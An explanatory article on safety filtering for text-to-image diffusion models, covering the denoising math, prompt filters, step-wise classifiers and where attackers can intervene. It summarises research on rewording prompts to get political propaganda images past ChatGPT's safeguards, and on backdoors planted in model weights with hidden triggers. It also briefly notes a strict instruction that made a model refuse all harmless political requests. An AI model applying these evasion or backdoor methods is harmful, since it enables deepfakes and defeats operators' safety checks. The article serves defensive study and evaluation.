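# Safety checks during diffusion image generation: points of attack, step-wise classifiers and the limits of prompt screening

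## How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. It starts with random noise and removes it a little at a time until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 3 and Imagen are well-known examples. Some diffusion models run only on their makers' servers, while others are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

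Operators of diffusion models usually want to block images that their policies forbid, which this field calls unsafe content. Many papers use the term NSFW ("not safe for work") instead, which suggests nudity but covers more. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) uses seven categories: illegal activity, hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, harassment and shocking images. The worst images are themselves illegal, such as sexual images of children, or harm a real person, such as fake nudes. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), the first paper to produce high-quality images with the method, already listed fake images of prominent people for political purposes among the likely misuses.

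An operator can put a safety check in three places. A prompt filter checks the user's text before generation starts. A step-wise classifier reads the model's internal state at one or more points during generation and predicts whether the image will be unsafe. An output filter checks the finished image before the user sees it. The internal state is neither text nor a finished image, so evaluating a step-wise classifier requires some understanding of the math behind generation.

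### From prompt to pixels

Liu and colleagues divide Stable Diffusion's work into four stages. First, a text encoder, a separate network such as CLIP, turns the prompt into vectors of numbers. Second, the program fills an array called the latent with random numbers. Third, the main network processes the latent repeatedly, typically 50 times. In each pass, called a denoising step, it predicts the noise in the latent, and a rule called the scheduler removes part of that noise. Fourth, a decoder converts the final latent into pixels.

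Working on a latent saves computation. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that generating 50,000 sample images with such a model takes about five days on one A100 graphics processor. Much of that computation goes into detail that no viewer would notice. They therefore first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder shrinks the image by some factor on each side and a decoder restores it. With a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, which has 64 times fewer positions than the image has pixels. All the denoising happens on that grid, and a single pass through the decoder then converts the result to pixels.

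A safety filter therefore has no image to check until the decoder runs. The decoder can run early, at any step, but Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLOWGUARD* that doing this repeatedly takes a lot of time and memory.

The prompt acts at every step through cross-attention layers, which Rombach and colleagues added to the network. In these layers, each position in the latent takes in information from the encoded words, more from the words that match it than from the others. The image also depends on the random starting latent, so the same prompt can give a harmless image from one random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) and a forbidden one from another.

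Fifty steps is conventional, but the number can vary. Ho and colleagues used 1,000, while newer models such as SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell need very few. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) measures the image quality of these newer models at four steps. In its tests, reducing the number of steps raised the share of unsafe images, for both violence and nudity. A step-wise classifier therefore has fewer chances to check the image in a four-step model, even though such a model is more likely to produce unsafe images when undefended.

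### The noise equation

The network learns its job on pictures that its trainers have spoiled on purpose. They take a clean latent $z_0$, draw random noise $e$ of the same size, choose a noise level $t$, and mix the two:

$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,e$$

The number $a_t$ sets the proportions of picture and noise in the mixture, which ranges from almost clean when $a_t$ is near 1 to almost pure noise when it is near 0. The square roots keep the spread of the values constant when picture and noise have the same spread. Ho and colleagues, who worked on pixels and write $\bar\alpha_t$ for $a_t$, lower it over 1,000 levels to roughly 0.00004, where the picture contributes less than one percent of the mixture's amplitude.

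The subscript $t$ increases with the amount of noise, so the first denoising step has the largest $t$ and the last has the smallest. Step numbering starts from different ends in different papers, so "step 5" may be nearly pure noise in one and a nearly finished picture in another.

In training, the network receives $z_t$, the level $t$ and the encoded prompt, and returns its estimate of $e$, the predicted noise $\hat e$. The training procedure penalises the squared difference between $\hat e$ and $e$. One could ask the network for the clean picture instead. Ho and colleagues tried that early on and got worse images. Nothing is lost by asking for the noise, because the clean picture follows from it by algebra. Put $\hat e$ in place of $e$ in the equation above and solve for $z_0$:

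$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat e}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

The estimated clean image is a preview of the finished picture, available at every step. Strictly, it is an estimated clean latent until the decoder turns it into pixels. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) decodes this estimate partway through generation and scores the result for unsafe content.

### Why early previews are blurred

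How far can one trust the preview? Subtract the true $z_0$ from the estimate and most terms cancel. What remains is the error in the predicted noise, multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}}$$

For example, a number in the latent might have a true clean value of 0.5 and be mixed with a noise value of 1.0, which the network predicts as 0.9, an error of 0.1. Early in generation, at $a_t = 0.05$, the mixture is about 1.09 and the formula returns an estimated clean value of 0.94, which is off by about 0.44. Late in generation, at $a_t = 0.9$, the same prediction error gives an estimate of 0.53, which is off by only about 0.03. For scale, Ho and colleagues' pixel values run from −1 to 1, so 0.44 is more than a fifth of the range from black to white. A real network won't make equal errors at both noise levels, but the example shows that the formula magnifies errors much more when there is more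 noise.

*Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (Wang and Vastola, 2023) explains why an early preview looks blurred rather than noisy. A network that minimises squared error does best by returning the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind the noisy one. At the start, nearly any picture could lie behind the noise, so the estimate is close to the average of the training images, which is smooth but still looks like a picture.

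Their example is a portrait of an aristocrat. A rough outline, a generic face-like shape, is there at the first step. Blobs appear where hair and body will be, then coarse features and colours; a blob above the head turns into a hat; the fine detail of face and clothes comes last. (Someone who decodes the noisy latent itself sees something quite different, a complete picture that seems to emerge from behind static.)

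Wang and Vastola also derive the order in which features appear, assuming for simplicity that the training images follow a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. A feature appears in the preview at about the point where the variance of its scaled signal equals that of the noise. In the notation above, a feature that varies across the training images with variance $\lambda$ appears around $a_t = 1/(1+\lambda)$. A feature with variance 9 appears at $a_t = 0.1$, when the latent is still mostly noise, and one with variance 1/9 appears only at $a_t = 0.9$. Large shapes and overall layout vary a lot between images and texture varies little, so the outline appears before the details. Real images don't follow a bell-shaped distribution, but Wang and Vastola found their solution accurate for the first phase of generation in trained models, the phase that matters for early detection.

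If this is right, what an early check can detect depends on what the operator forbids. A large nude figure should be detectable in the preview quite soon, but a small emblem on a sleeve probably will not be, because even a better classifier cannot recover a detail that the generation process has yet to determine.

### The newer recipe: flow matching

Stable Diffusion 3 and its successor 3.5 use a different mixture, as does Flux. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, describe it as a straight line between picture and noise:

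$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,e$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and the network predicts the direction of the line, the velocity $v = e - z_0$. Substituting shows that the estimated clean image is now simply

$$\hat z_0 = z_t - t\,\hat v$$

with $\hat v$ for the network's prediction. The name for this family is flow matching, or rectified flow for the straight-line version. Researchers often call these models diffusion models all the same, as *ConceptAttention* (2025) does "for convenience". Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, give one formula for the preview that covers both families, and they use it for safety checks on the old Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on 3.5-medium alike.

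A change of formula can't remove the blur in early previews, because the blur comes from what the latent does not yet determine. With the new formula, an error of 0.1 in the velocity can never become more than 0.1 in the estimate, since $t$ is at most 1. But the velocity contains the unknown clean picture, so the network has to predict the picture directly, and at pure noise its best prediction is again based on the average training image. If the error is measured in the implied noise instead, the multiplier is $t/(1-t)$, which grows without limit towards the noisy end, as the older one does. Sakurai and colleagues say that fine details in their own estimate may be unreliable at high noise, while the overall content is already visible.

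### Classifier-free guidance

Left to the procedure so far, a model follows its prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the network runs twice on the same latent, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat e_{\text{guided}} = \hat e_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\hat e_{\text{prompt}} - \hat e_{\text{empty}})$$

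With a scale $s$ of 1, the prompt has its ordinary effect. If the network predicts 0.5 for one entry of the latent without the prompt and 0.6 with it, a scale of 5 gives a guided value of 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.0, which is higher than both predictions. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight $w$, where $s = 1 + w$.) One network can make both predictions because its trainers randomly blank out the prompt for some of the training examples. Raising the scale improves individual images but narrows the range of different images.

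Classifier-free guidance is named in contrast to an older method, which steered generation with the gradients of an image classifier. Ho and Salimans note that this classifier must be trained on noisy images, so an off-the-shelf one generally won't work. Safety engineers have since encountered the same problem when applying output filters to half-finished images.

Guidance affects detection in two ways. First, the sampler computes its clean estimate from the guided noise, so the preview is shifted towards the prompt and is no longer the pure average that Wang and Vastola analyse. Second, the bracketed term in the formula isolates the prompt's effect at a given step, with the latent held fixed. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) builds a detector on the corresponding difference between the network's activations with and without the prompt.

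### Measuring a filter

Filters make two kinds of mistake, which papers report using a few measures. As an invented example, suppose users send 1,000 requests, 100 of which would produce unsafe images, and a filter performs as follows.

| | Image would be unsafe | Image would be harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Filter lets it pass | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

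The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of unsafe cases that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 90 of 135, or about 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, about 0.77 here, and it drops sharply if either is low.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 94.5%, but a filter that never flags anything would score 90% on the same requests.

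Precision and F1 also depend on how common unsafe requests are. If unsafe requests fall from 10% of traffic to 1% and the filter stays the same, precision drops from 67% to about 15%, because false alarms make up a much larger share of what the filter flags. The true-positive and false-positive rates don't change. A filter's precision will therefore be higher on a test set in which half the cases are unsafe than in almost any real service.

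Most classifiers output a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more unsafe cases but also more harmless ones. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

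AUROC doesn't measure whether a filter's threshold is well set. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation service on plain prompts and on adversarial prompts written to slip past filters. Its average AUROC was 91%, but its average accuracy was only 62%, presumably because the scores ranked the prompts well and the threshold was poorly suited to that test. The paper also reports the false-positive rate at the threshold where the filter catches 95% of unsafe cases, which is more relevant to an operator.

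Yang, Huang and colleagues label the prompt as safe or unsafe, while Liu and colleagues label the image that a given model makes from a given prompt and seed. A prompt filter classifies a prompt the same way for every seed, so if one prompt yields both safe and unsafe images, the filter must be wrong about some of those images under Liu and colleagues' labels.

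## Where an attacker or a safety filter can intervene

*JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin, Weng and colleagues, defines the simplest model of a protected image service as a prompt checker, followed by a diffusion model and an image checker. It counts an attack as successful if the attacker's altered prompt passes the prompt checker, the resulting image passes the image checker, and the image is both harmful and recognisably what the attacker originally wanted. The last condition excludes prompts that pass the filters only because they no longer ask for anything forbidden.

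Jin and colleagues treat the diffusion model as a single box that takes in text and produces a picture. That is about right for a user of a hosted service. Someone could also change or check the outcome at several points inside the box, but few people have access to them.

### Three attackers

A user of a hosted service can send a text prompt and perhaps choose a seed or upload an image. Everything else happens on the operator's servers. The user sees a finished picture or a refusal and can try again with other words or another seed until the operator suspends the account.

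Someone who can alter the pipeline has more options. This could be an employee, an intruder on the operator's servers, or a supplier, such as the publisher of a base model or add-on that the operator installs. A supplier can affect the images without logging in to the service.

A holder of open weights runs the model on their own machine and can change anything, including whether any filter runs at all.

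Attack papers usually divide attacks by how the attacker finds a working prompt. White-box methods need access to the model's internals, while black-box methods need only the ability to send prompts and see the results. An attacker can use a white-box method against a hosted service by downloading an open model, using its internals to compute an adversarial prompt, and submitting that prompt to a service built on the same or a similar model. A hosted user may therefore know a great deal about the intermediate steps without being able to change them.

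### The stages in order

| Stage | What an attacker could change | What a defender could observe | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | Training examples; the weights themselves | The model's origin; its behaviour on test prompts | Developer, suppliers, holders of open weights |
| Prompt | Wording, spelling, language | The full text and the account's earlier requests | Every user |
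| Text encoder | The encoder's weights; the vectors it passes on | The vectors | Operator, suppliers, holders of open weights |
| Starting noise or uploaded image | The seed; the picture; how much noise covers it | The seed and the upload | Users, if the service allows it; operator; holders of open weights |
| Each denoising step | The latent, the predicted noise, the prompt in use, the guidance scale | All of these, plus the network's activations and the estimated clean image | Operator, holders of open weights |
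| Decoder | Its weights; the latent it receives | The final latent and the pixels | Operator, suppliers, holders of open weights |
| Finished image | The pixels | The complete picture | Operator before delivery, the user afterwards |

Some settings don't fit neatly into one row of the table. If a service lets users choose the guidance scale, they can influence every step, but only through a single value set before generation starts. If it lets them choose the number of steps, they also control how many times a step-wise classifier can check the image.

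The text encoder has its own row because a filter reads the prompt's words, while the image model uses vectors that the encoder computes from them. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, demonstrated the difference with Stable Diffusion. Its encoder adds a marker at the end of the prompt and repeats it to fill a fixed length. The encoder works from left to right, so the vectors for these markers can carry information from the whole prompt. Yi and colleagues swapped the markers' vectors within 3,000 pairs of prompts and left the words' vectors in place. The images then tended to match the prompt that supplied the marker vectors, especially in overall shape.

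Only someone with access to the pipeline's internals can make this swap, because users of a hosted service submit text and the encoder computes the vectors from it. A filter that checks only the text would not detect the swap.

### What each step settles

The row for denoising steps covers 50 separate points in a typical run, and some of these steps affect the final image much more than others. Liu and colleagues ran the first step of Stable Diffusion with a violent prompt about a girl covered in blood in a bathroom, then used a harmless prompt about a dog on grass for all the remaining steps. The finished picture still contained blood.

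This is a single illustrative example. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the same thing happens with other prompts and seeds, so it doesn't show that step 1 generally decides whether an image is unsafe. *AID* (2024), a paper on blending images, has a similar but less extreme case. A 25-step run was guided by the word "dog" for the first 5 steps and then by "car", and it produced a dog.

Yi and colleagues measured the effect on a much larger scale. They generated 30,000 images from ordinary captions, using the prompt for only the first part of each run and no prompt for the rest. They then compared each image with the one from a run that used the prompt throughout, using a CLIP-based similarity score that equals 1 for identical images.

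| Steps that used the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PixArt-alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| First 20 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| First 10 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| None | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The bottom row is the right baseline, because even a picture made without the prompt scores above 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the first 20 steps recover about 94% of the possible gain in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only about 46% in PixArt-alpha, a newer model built on a different type of network. The first 10 steps recover about 65% and 25%, respectively. A check at step 10 may therefore work well on one model but come too early on another.

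Yi and colleagues also tried the reverse, leaving the prompt out at the start and adding it later. The prompt lost most of its influence if it was missing from the first 20 steps. Their explanation is that coarse shapes survive more noise than fine detail, which fits Wang and Vastola's account of previews.

Still, removing a prompt is a gentler test than replacing it, because nothing in these runs pulled the picture towards a different subject after step 20. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to what an attacker would do partway through a run. Each run started with a neutral prompt, such as one for a photo of a person, and switched at a chosen step to a prompt that added something, such as old age. A vision-language model (a model that answers questions about pictures) then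 judged whether the person in the finished picture looked old. The researchers repeated this for every step and many seeds to estimate the probability that a request made at a given step still takes effect. They covered five models and about 800 descriptions.

Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be introduced early in the run. Age and gender could still change around the middle, and accessories later still. On a scale from 1 at the noisy start to 0 at the end, the chance of adding an accessory fell to 50% at 0.41 in Stable Diffusion XL, 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Most features settled earlier and more abruptly in the two flow-matching models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, than in the older kind of model.

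How late a feature can be added also depends on the scene. A cat can be added to a living room fairly late in the run, but a horse has to be added early. In general, features that were unusual for their surroundings had to be added earlier. If this carries over to unsafe content, an attacker with access to the intermediate steps could add a plausible detail quite late, but would need to act early to put something incongruous into a harmless scene. That is far from certain, because the concepts that Sammani and colleagues list are ordinary ones, such as animals, clothing and weather, with no violent or sexual category.

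The studies differ on when the main object is determined. *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) split the run into three intervals and changed one word of the prompt in each. The first interval determined the layout, the second the shapes of the objects and the third their texture. *An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (2023) used four stages and still got a cat when the prompt asked for a cow in both the first and last stages. In *AID*, however, starting briefly with "dog" was enough to determine the main object.

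The different models and pairs of words may fully explain the difference. The blood in Liu and colleagues' example could also be an easier case than a cow, because it consists largely of colour and large patches, and Sammani and colleagues found that colour is among the features that settle early. A weapon in someone's hand might behave more like an accessory. I would expect a single early check to do better on blood than on weapons.

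A defender also needs to know when evidence of what the image will show becomes readable, which may not be when the outcome settles. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) examined activations in Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5 and found a stable outline of the main objects by a time of 0.2 to 0.3, apparently counted from the noisy start. Fine detail was still missing then.

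### Starting from an uploaded image

Many image models can also start from an uploaded picture, in which case the program may skip the early denoising steps. The encoder turns the picture into a clean latent. The program then adds noise to the latent and denoises from that level instead of starting with pure noise. With a schedule of 50 steps, it might add enough noise to enter at step 31 and run only the last 20. The layout then comes mostly from the upload, and the prompt affects whatever the noise has obscured. Adding more noise increases the prompt's influence and preserves less of the original.

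When users can upload an image with their prompt, screening only the prompt can miss unsafe content in the upload. Checking the upload for unsafe content isn't sufficient either, because someone who wants a fake nude can start from an ordinary photograph of a clothed person. The operator has to consider the image and the text together, and then check the output.

A step-wise classifier built to read step 5 gets no input if a run starts from an image and enters at step 31. The first preview in such a run is much clearer, because the preview formula multiplies errors in the predicted noise by about 4.4 at $a_t = 0.05$ but only by 1 at $a_t = 0.5$. However, the defender has less time to act on it. So it makes sense to tie the classifier to a noise level rather than to the number of steps since the run began, and to test it separately on such runs.

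Inversion is a second way to start from a picture. The program runs a deterministic sampler backwards to find a noisy latent from which the model would regenerate the upload, then runs the sampler forwards with changes. *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* (Beerens and Higham, 2025) describes inversion as a common first step in attacks that subtly alter an existing image to fool a classifier. To modify the inverted latent directly, an attacker needs access to the pipeline, which a user who only uploads a file doesn't have.

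### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model. The model works normally until a particular trigger appears, then produces what the attacker chose. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a backdoor could reach a hosted service. The attacker uploads a compromised model to a public repository, and a company downloads it, trains it further on private data and puts it online without knowing about the backdoor.

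The attacker can plant the behaviour at several of the stages in the table. Poisoned training examples can link a trigger to a chosen picture. A tampered text encoder can map the trigger to the vectors of a different prompt. An attacker can also edit a small number of weights in the cross-attention layers without any training, or hide the behaviour in a separate add-on. Some attacks put the trigger in the starting noise instead of the text.

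An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses which words will produce an unsafe image, whereas one who writes an adversarial prompt has to find words that an untampered model already turns into unsafe images and that the filter fails to recognise. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests triggers that include an invisible character, a look-alike letter from another alphabet and an everyday phrase. Even a careful reader would see nothing objectionable in the phrase, because only the model's weights connect it to the forbidden image. The person who types it may be a customer who doesn't know about the backdoor, and an operator who tests the model on normal prompts before launch will see normal pictures.

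A filter that checks the image during or after generation can in principle catch unsafe images from a backdoor as well, without information about the trigger. But some step-wise classifiers reuse parts of the image model. Liu and colleagues, for example, reuse weights from its cross-attention layers, a kind of layer that some backdoors alter. An operator who builds such a classifier from an untrusted download could therefore copy tampered weights into it.

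There are also detectors for backdoors as such, and they rely on the intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues compare the predicted noise at neighbouring steps:

$$D_t = \text{mean squared difference between } \hat e_t \text{ and } \hat e_{t-1}$$

In their tests, this quantity stayed stable with normal prompts but jumped at certain steps with a trigger, as the model departed from its usual path towards the attacker's target. An outside auditor can compute it from logs of the predicted noise and a baseline of 500 clean samples, without seeing the company's weights. Across five kinds of attack, they report that detection accuracy improved by an average of 11% over earlier methods. The auditor relies on the company for both the logs and the clean samples, which is reasonable if the company installed a bad model by mistake but less so if it has something to hide.

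Li and colleagues take a more general approach. They train a small predictor on harmless runs only, to forecast how a summary of the attention maps, latent and predicted noise will change from one step to the next. They treat a run as suspicious if it departs too far from the forecast.

Their argument for why this should work assumes that the predictor's error on normal behaviour is at most $\eta$ and that the backdoor pushes one step off course by $\delta$. The forecast is then wrong by at most $\eta$ on a clean run and at least $\delta - \eta$ on a triggered one, so the two are certain to be distinguishable only if $\delta > 2\eta$. In theory, an attacker could stay below that limit by spreading the change over many steps. The bound also requires the predictor to be accurate around the triggered run, although it was trained only on harmless ones.

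Neither method checks for unsafe content. Both should flag a backdoor that turns dogs into zebras, but they may not flag a plainly worded violent prompt on a clean model. An operator who uses other people's weights needs this kind of check in addition to a content filter.

Tampering doesn't require a trigger. Beerens and Higham altered Stable Diffusion 2 so that its pictures looked normal but misled an object classifier. The classifier's accuracy on pictures of one type of fish fell from 90% to 3%, though for some other objects it barely changed. Beerens and Higham didn't test safety filters, but an output filter is also an image classifier, so the result is a reason to care where a model's weights came from.

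### Whether more steps help the attacker

Each step of a 50-step diffusion model could be seen as a separate point of attack. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar argument, that attackers can target every stage of generation, so a filter at one fixed stage leaves the others exposed. To support this, it includes an experiment in which an attacker changes both the prompt and the latent partway through a run.

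The argument is correct about what is technically possible, but the paper's main text doesn't say who the attacker is or how they got access to a half-finished latent. A customer of a hosted service normally provides their input before the first step and gets the picture after the last, with no way to alter the latent at the 50 points in between. The operator can inspect it at every one of those points, so the additional steps help the defender against this attacker.

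Someone who holds open weights can intervene at every step, but can also delete the step-wise classifier, which is much easier than evading it. The same is true of an intruder with full control of the server. A check during generation is useful against tampering only when the attacker can affect the latent or the weights but not the check. A supplier of a backdoored model is in that position if the operator's classifier comes from somewhere else. A customer is also in that position on a platform that runs users' own add-ons or sampling code but keeps the safety check out of their reach.

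These cases are real, and an operator should know whether any applies. A company that runs its own model and accepts only text prompts from users has little reason to prepare for an outsider editing latents at step 25, and more reason to check where the model came from.

A user of a hosted model can still influence the intermediate steps. The prompt acts on every step through cross-attention, and an attacker can use a similar open model to search for wording that keeps the early steps looking harmless. But users can influence these steps only through the text, seed or image they submit at the start, and the operator can examine all of these before generation begins.

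## Screening the prompt before generation starts

For most requests, the first check is a prompt filter. Commercial operators publish little about theirs. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) could report only that Midjourney and Leonardo.ai appeared to use lists of forbidden words, and that DALL·E 3 combined such a list, a language model that processes prompts, and a classifier for finished images. Researchers have described their own filters in more detail.

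### How the filters decide

A word list blocks any prompt that contains a listed term. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for testing the safety of image models, includes a list with 14 categories. Most categories, such as drug crimes and bloody content, have about 20 terms each, but logos (440), political figures (202) and cartoon characters (198) together make up more than three quarters of the list.

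The uneven lengths make sense. A cartoon character has one or two names, and a user who wants that character will normally type one of them. There are countless ways to describe an injury, and many of the words also appear in harmless prompts. (A filter that blocks "blood" also blocks blood oranges.)

A text classifier is a neural network trained on labelled examples to score text, so it can flag a prompt that contains no word on a blocklist. NSFW-T, a free classifier that several papers use for comparison, is built on DistilBERT, a small language model. It flags prompts at a score of 0.5, according to *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how safety filters treat dialect. Detoxify was trained to detect toxic comments, which is a rather different task from screening image prompts, because a prompt for a gory picture need not insult anyone. OpenAI's moderation service returns a separate score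 for each of several kinds of harm.

An operator can also use a large language model to screen the prompt. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and that attackers can still get past it.

*InGuard* (2026) points out that text classifiers often use their own compact encoder instead of the image model's. The classifier and the image model can therefore encode the same words differently, and an attacker may find a prompt that passes the classifier but still produces a harmful image.

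Latent Guard narrows this gap by starting from the vectors that the image model's own text encoder produces. The operator keeps a list of forbidden concepts, much like a word list. For each concept $c$, a small added network computes one vector for the concept, $h_c$, and one for the prompt, $h_{p,c}$. The prompt's vector depends on the concept, because the network uses cross-attention to give more weight to the words that bear on it. In "a man gets murdered", only the last word matters for the concept "murder". The filter blocks the prompt if it lies too close to any concept:

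$$\min_c\, D(h_c, h_{p,c}) < \gamma$$

Here $D$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles, and $\gamma$ is the threshold. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.4, the filter blocks a prompt at a distance of 0.9 from "nudity", 0.8 from "drugs" and 0.2 from "murder", because one distance below the threshold is enough.

To train the added network, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues had a language model write unsafe prompts around 578 concepts and a harmless version of each prompt, such as "a man gets kissed" for the murder example. Training pulls the unsafe prompt's vector towards the concept and pushes the harmless prompt's vector away. Since the two prompts share most of their words, the network can't succeed by associating murder with a shared word such as "man". The text encoder stays unchanged. An operator can add a concept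 later, such as the name of a new president, without retraining, and the researchers kept another 145 concepts out of training to test how well that works.

GuardT2I also starts from the encoder's vectors, but it uses a language model to turn them back into a readable sentence. A word list and a classifier then check that sentence. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes GuardT2I as focused on ungrammatical adversarial prompts. If the encoder maps a string of near-nonsense to a forbidden scene, the language model should return a plain description of the scene. A human moderator could also read that description, which is more useful than a numerical distance such as 0.2. The method depends on an accurate translation and on the word list and classifier that check it.

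Because both methods work on vectors, they could in principle notice a mismatch between the words and what the encoder makes of them.

### What a check on the text does well

Filtering a prompt takes little compute compared with generating an image. Latent Guard uses the output of the text encoder, which has to process the prompt anyway, and its concept vectors can be computed once and stored. Each request therefore adds only a pass through a small network. If the filter blocks a prompt, no denoising steps are run, whereas a step-wise classifier that stops generation at step 15 has already used the compute for 15 steps.

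A filter that reads only text needs no access to the image model. A company that rents an image model can therefore put such a filter in front of it and keep the same filter when it changes models.

The filter also acts before any image exists. This is an advantage over an output filter when the content is illegal to produce at all, because an output filter can only withhold an image that the program has already made.

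Prompt screening can be very good at stopping plainly worded requests for prohibited images. Choi, Heo and colleagues (*PC²*, 2026) wrote 240 English prompts for fake pictures of 36 real public figures. About half paired the person with a charged object or gesture, such as an extremist flag, and the rest put a political slogan in the picture. They submitted the prompts through ChatGPT's web interface to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which pass image requests to a separate image model. All three models refused every prompt.

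That result is for a whole product, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of it came from a prompt filter. The language model that interprets the request may itself have refused, and an image check may have stopped some pictures. But political images are probably easier to check from the text, because whether a picture of a person with a flag breaks the rules depends on who the person is and which flag it is, and a plain prompt names both. When Choi and colleagues ran open-source image filters on fake political pictures produced by their attack, Stable Diffusion's own safety checker flagged 33% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and a filter called Falconsai flagged 1.4%. Their best result was 48%, with very few false positives, from a version of the LlavaGuard image filter adapted to political content.

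### Wording that hides the intent

People can write an adversarial prompt by hand, by rephrasing a request, or use white-box or black-box methods that search for wording automatically. The prompt may be a fluent description, a sentence with altered spelling, or a string of words that no person would write. Odd strings are easier for a filter to distinguish from ordinary requests than fluent descriptions are.

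Choi and colleagues reworded their 240 political prompts and tried again. They counted an attempt as a success only if the product made a picture, the picture kept the political meaning, and the public figure was recognisable. Five people judged the pictures. The table also gives results for a cruder version of the attack, which chose among rewordings at random.

| Interface | Plain prompts that succeeded | Reworded at random | Reworded with selection |
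|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 28% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 25% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 32% | 76% |

The highest figure, 86%, drew attention when Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* covered the study in January 2026. The random column may worry an operator more, because the attack still succeeded in at least a quarter of cases without any search for the best wording. It succeeded somewhat less often against the newer models than against GPT-4o, but more often against GPT-5.1 than against GPT-5. Choi and colleagues ran the tests in November 2025, so the rates don't reflect safeguards that OpenAI has added since.

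Rewording a prompt often fails because the new wording no longer produces the intended picture. Choi and colleagues also tried three older methods on GPT-4o, using only the prompts about objects and gestures, and none succeeded more than about 8% of the time. These methods swap sensitive terms for milder ones, and the resulting pictures tended to show an anonymous person or an innocuous object. Prompts for a better image model would be harder to filter, because the model could draw the right picture from a vaguer description.

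As a defence, Choi and colleagues tried translating each prompt into the language most closely tied to its political subject before checking it. This cut the attack's success rate to between 14 and 18%, and adding an image check that takes account of political content lowered it to 11%. Help Net Security reports that the study also tested adding a strict instruction to the language model. This stopped every attack, but in some tests it also made the model refuse every harmless political request.

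### How many unsafe prompts the filters catch

The political study gives a pass rate for a product. To compare the filters themselves, one has to run them on the same prompts with the same allowance for false alarms. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, the paper on the difference between activations with and without the prompt, does this for three prompt filters. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* uses six collections of prompts for nudity and two for violence, and sets each filter's threshold so that it flags 5% of 300 harmless prompts. These are the shares of unsafe prompts that the filters caught with Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over the collections:

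| Filter | Nudity | Violence | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (NSFW-T) | 22% | 28% | 25% |
| Latent Guard | 43% | 37% | 40% |
| GuardT2I | 59% | 21% | 40% |

Across the five image models tested, the averages for Latent Guard and GuardT2I both stay between 40 and 43%. The text classifier's average is the same for all five because the classifier never uses the image model.

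At a setting that blocks one harmless request in 20, the better filters still let most unsafe prompts through. If 1% of requests are unsafe, then out of every 1,000 requests, such a filter catches 4 of the 10 unsafe ones and blocks about 50 harmless ones.

Latent Guard and GuardT2I have equal averages, but GuardT2I is clearly better on nudity and clearly worse on violence. Its results on single collections range from 17 to 85%. An operator who worries mainly about gore would be badly served by choosing GuardT2I for its nudity results.

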